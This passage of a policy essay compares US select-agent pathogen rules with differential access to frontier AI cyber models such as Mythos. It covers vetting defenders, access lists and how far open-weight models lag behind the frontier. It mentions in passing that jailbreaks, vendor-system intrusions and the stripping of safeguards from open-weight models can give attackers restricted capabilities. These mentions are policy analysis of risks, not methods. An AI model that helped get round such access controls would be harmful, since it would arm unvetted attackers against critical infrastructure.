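The current rules require much more proof. A laboratory must kill the pathogen using a procedure it has validated with data, then test the material to confirm that the pathogen is dead. The scientist in charge signs a certificate, and a copy goes with every shipment. If the laboratory learns of a failure after the material has moved, the Responsible Official must report it to CDC or APHIS immediately. In January 2017, the government amended all the sections that contain these duties, probably in response to Dugway.

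Even so, the laboratory that wants to ship the material still decides whether it is dead, and the government doesn't routinely learn who receives it. Prior approval of changes would not have helped at Dugway, because on paper the laboratory was not shipping live agent. Notification might have helped. If Dugway had sent the government each recipient's name when it shipped the supposedly dead material, officials could have started warning people the day they learned it was live, and no laboratory would have had to wait for permission.

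Regulators are still deciding what should happen when someone finds an agent they are not registered to hold. A proposed rule of January 2024, published on GovInfo, would require people to report such discoveries and would clarify the provisions on inactivating agents. In 2026, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, CDC proposed a new form for these reports. The form will not help laboratories that do not realise they have such an agent.

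The release of Fable 5 rested on a similar belief, that safeguards had made an otherwise restricted model safe. A serious jailbreak would have given the restricted capabilities to unvetted users who were on no access list. Part 73 covers a similar case, that of weakened strains of a pathogen. Officials can exempt a strain, but if someone restores its virulence, the full rules apply to the restored strain.

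### What prior approval costs

Approval can take years. In 2024 officials were considering 15 applications for new registrations. They approved one of the three that had arrived that year. Two others dated from 2019. Officials finally approved one of them, and the other applicant withdrew. The applicants were probably responsible for some of the delay, since a laboratory can't pass an inspection until it has built its rooms and fixed any faults.

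Smaller changes can also mean a wait. Inspectors aim to send their final report within 30 business days, and did so for 88 per cent of the 164 reports they issued in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). If approval of a new room depends on an inspection, the room could stand empty for weeks after the inspectors leave.

The executive order that told officials to create Tier 1, reproduced by CustomsMobile, reports concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". It attributes this to limited coordination between agencies and differences in their oversight, security practices and inspections. Some of the burden may therefore have come from poor coordination rather than from prior approval itself.

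Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations, almost half as many as are still registered. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That may be the full explanation, but the requirements for inspections, FBI checks and an on-site Responsible Official also give a laboratory less reason to keep an agent it rarely uses.

A register like this might be manageable for a programme the size of Project Glasswing. Pathogen laboratories each generate about four reviewed amendments a year, so 200 members would generate roughly 830. Anthropic caps each organisation at 75 users in one of its two higher tiers and 25 in the other, so 200 organisations would have at most 15,000 or 5,000 users respectively. The FBI already keeps checks current on almost 9,000 people for the pathogen register. But it would probably find much less in its records about an engineer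 in Seoul than about one in Ohio, and an open programme with thousands of members would need far more staff.

### How a login differs from a vial

Escorts and locked freezers control access to a vial because it is in one place. A laboratory must log the name, date and time whenever someone enters an area where it keeps agents, but the log doesn't record what the person did there. By contrast, an AI developer can often read what a user asked the model to do, but may not know who was typing.

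The definition of access in Part 73 would still be useful for AI models. If access includes the ability to gain it, a list has to cover administrators who can create accounts, anyone who holds an API key, and contractors who can reach the model through a vendor's systems. A vendor's systems were the reported route into Mythos in April.

Inventories are less useful to AI developers. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported nine losses of agents in 2024; they recovered one, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. The laboratories noticed each case because the count was wrong. A stolen password doesn't change any count, so a developer has to look for unusual behaviour instead.

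Withdrawing access is much easier with software. When officials revoke a laboratory's registration, the laboratory still has the agents in its freezer and must guard them until it is told what to do with them. Someone also has to find and deal with every vial that was sent out by mistake. Anthropic, by contrast, took two models offline for everyone within hours on 12 June. Removing a name late from an AI access list is therefore usually less dangerous than removing one late from the pathogen register, unless the user has already found serious vulnerabilities or the developer has handed over the model's weights, which it cannot switch off remotely.

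## The proposal to give defenders access first

The pathogen rules are mainly meant to keep dangerous material away from the wrong people. Differential access is also meant to get a powerful tool to defenders before attackers have anything as good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term in May 2025, eleven months before Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* defines differential access as a strategy to "tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defense" by shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities.

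A developer that considers only misuse will turn away organisations that could have used its model safely, while capable attackers may steal the model, build their own or use an open one instead. IAPS calls the result an "offensive overhang" and argues that even the tightest restriction should give some defenders access.

### From open access to denial by default

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Example |
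|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, or many defenders with extra support | Early access for start-ups that build security tools for energy companies |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Verified defenders, in tiers | Vetted researchers can get exploits that the model refuses to write for others |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities | A select few | The model's operator runs simulated attacks for organisations that never use the model themselves |

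The choice depends first on what the model can do. IAPS suggests rating a model by its strongest area, on a scale from no cyber skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that is mediocre at everything except writing exploits would therefore count as dangerous. The developer also needs a specific goal. If it wants fewer flaws in open-source software, for example, maintainers and independent researchers are the obvious users.

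IAPS then rates each defender on criticality, meaning how much depends on it, and maturity, meaning how secure it is and how well it could use the model. Apple and Microsoft score high on both and get access first, along with critical organisations that need help, such as many energy operators. Independent researchers come next. They would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because so many of them would need monitoring. IAPS sets no cut-off for either measure and leaves detailed guidelines for sorting real organisations to later research.

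Part of the plan has since happened. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that their 2025 report proposed a small coalition of organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.

The first measurements are encouraging. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the publicly named Glasswing members with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the members more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but only because the total grew while the number exploited stayed the same. The extra disclosures seem not to have helped attackers, but there is no sign that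 attacks became rarer. Some of the difference between the groups may have causes other than early access, because Anthropic chose the members and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

### How to vet a defender

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a developer write separate policies on which uses qualify and which users to trust. Its model is banks, which US law requires to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. It also cites US guidance that gene-synthesis companies should check that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. This is harder than verifying identity because someone has to judge what counts as legitimate.

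*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes rules for renting large amounts of computing power. Customers would document their projects, and providers would check names against international watchlists and keep logs tied to each user.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and asking users for different proof for each. A moderately risky answer would require an identity check costing less than $2, and a high-risk answer would require a professional certificate. If the provider asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users are no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal. The idea is untested, and it suits biology better than cybersecurity. Governments already certify people to handle dangerous pathogens, whereas security certificates mostly prove skill, which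 a criminal may also have. Wybitul concedes that tying identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that some countries lack the necessary certificates.

### A water utility and its contractor

Suppose a regional utility supplies water to 400,000 people. Two employees look after its office network, its treatment plant runs on 20-year-old control equipment, and an outside contractor handles security for this utility and 29 others. The utility is highly critical, but its cybersecurity is not very mature.

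IAPS suggests that applicants for advanced access should need reasonably secure systems, a record of resolving incidents, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and no major regulatory violations. The utility, with two IT employees, would probably not qualify. IAPS recommends looking to the firms that support such operators, and it puts security service providers in the middle of its sample tiers. At that tier, the contractor could get help writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target.

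If the utility's network manager also wants a login, the utility has to pass the checks itself. The contractor may not qualify if it has a foreign parent or cannot say which of its staff used the model.

The type of work also matters, because the utility may not need a restricted model at first. IAPS looked at five cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure and judged that bad configuration was the main problem in all five. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, for example, remote-management pages were exposed and poorly protected. A general-release model can help look for mistakes like that.

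The utility must also be able to act on what the contractor finds. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that utilities run all day and that patching every flaw is disruptive and often unnecessary. Cutting a vulnerable machine off from the network is sometimes better. If the utility has nobody who can do either, a list of the plant's flaws will mostly help anyone who steals it.

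If the contractor does get access, the list should name both organisations, in different roles:

| What the list records | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | The contractor, by legal name and registration number, with the team that may log in |
| Protected organisation | The utility, which has no login |
| Permitted work | Tests on specified networks, with the utility's written permission; no live tests on the treatment plant |
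| Who answers for it | A manager at the contractor, and someone at the utility who can confirm the permission |
| End date | When the contract ends, or earlier if the contractor changes owner |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that all use of the most capable systems should be traceable to an accountable party. If a water utility hired a contractor to test its network, the developer would need the contractor's name to know who was using the model and the utility's name to tell whether a request to break into the network was authorised.

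### Small organisations wait longest

Glasswing started with some of the world's largest technology companies and expanded in June to include power, water and healthcare organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon worry about hospitals, utilities and ports, which run critical systems but struggle to hire security staff. Many have got by because skilled attackers were scarce, and cheap AI attacks could change that.

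The objection is stronger outside the countries that have access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that no African organisation was in the Mythos programme, and that no African government could change this through its own policy. It argues that once similar models spread, attackers will benefit before poorly funded defenders do. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also reports concern about a global gap.

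The usual reply is that when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the patch. Mosk found that independent researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Companies without Mythos may therefore also have benefited from more attention from skilled people.

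This is a good reply for widely used software, but it does little for a utility with a badly configured login page. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the patches. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than tiering access, which is mostly right for the utility.

Supporters of differential access accept much of this. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and want the US government to secure access to cheaper ones too. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. This kind of help would probably do more for the water utility than access to a restricted model.

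### Power over competitors

Whoever picks the members chooses among companies that compete with one another, and sometimes with the developer. A start-up that scans code for customers could lose them to a rival that has access to Mythos. The independent researchers in Mosk's study, whom companies pay for each valid report, faced a similar problem. They stayed in business by looking elsewhere, which a start-up that depends on one large customer might not be able to do.

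IAPS suggests that an independent body could vet applicants, particularly the developer's competitors, and that developers should be open about how they choose. It leaves the antitrust questions to others. An independent body would make individual decisions fairer, but the developer would still set the price and decide how much computing capacity each member gets.

A broader programme also makes a developer's claims easier to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed group with a programme like OpenAI's, which admits many verified defenders and so lets more organisations test whether reported results hold up on different software.

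### More members, more leaks

Restricting a model makes everyone with access to it a more attractive target. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that the programme is then only as secure as the least secure of the developer, its contractors and the members.

One remedy is to give members a narrower model. IAPS suggests a version that is good only at security work, so that a thief would get no help with biological weapons. Another is to give most organisations a service instead of a login, as the water contractor would. If each organisation with a login has a 1 per cent yearly risk of a serious leak, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 26 per cent with logins at all 30 utilities, and 1 per cent with a login only at the contractor. But a leak at the contractor could expose the flaws of all 30 utilities at once, so the contractor should store each client's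 findings separately and delete them after the repairs.

### How long a restriction can help

Restricting access gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack a comparable model. Attackers may get one when somebody releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't ban users or withdraw copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

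On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was released. For long attacks, the range is accurate for GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag.

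The simulations had no active defenders, and the tests covered only cyber skills. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Most importantly, the models that the open models matched all predate Mythos Preview. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will make the same large jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mosk reported in November that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a US government test of exploit writing, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, and that the Chinese models available during the study period were behind Mythos.

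Other estimates vary. Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) reports that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said in June that open models might be five to seven months behind. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either already has capabilities like those of the new frontier models or will have them in slightly less than a year. These estimates don't all measure the same thing. A secret model in a Chinese government laboratory would end defenders' head start against China's intelligence services, but not against ordinary criminal gangs.

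If open models took 4 to 7 months to catch up with Mythos Preview, one would match it between early August and early November 2026. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June would have had two to five months to prepare, and the original partners would have had at least four.

After that, keeping defenders away from Mythos Preview would protect very little, because attackers would have an equivalent model. Theirs would probably be cheaper too, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. But closed models improve in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, by the time open models matched a closed model, the best closed models would handle tasks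 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that model could. An access list can therefore stay useful for the newest model after it stops being useful for an older one.

### Vetting against a deadline

Vetting and repairs both use up part of the head start. If vetting takes two months and fixing the flaws takes another six weeks, a defender with a lead of eight months, the figure that Ee and Kraprayoon gave for open models in June, has four and a half months to look for flaws. Halving the lead to four months would leave only two weeks, a cut of almost nine tenths.

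The harm from admitting a spy also changes over time. A spy admitted on the first day has the model ahead of other attackers until an open equivalent appears, but that advantage lasts only a week if the spy is admitted a week before then. Strict checks therefore make most sense at the start, and a developer should speed them up as open models catch up. It could give applicants limited access after a few days of identity checks, then check who owns them before allowing anything riskier.

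Better still, the developer could do most of the vetting before the model is ready, because the water contractor's owners, staff and clients don't depend on which model comes out next. On launch day, the developer would only need to confirm that nothing had changed.
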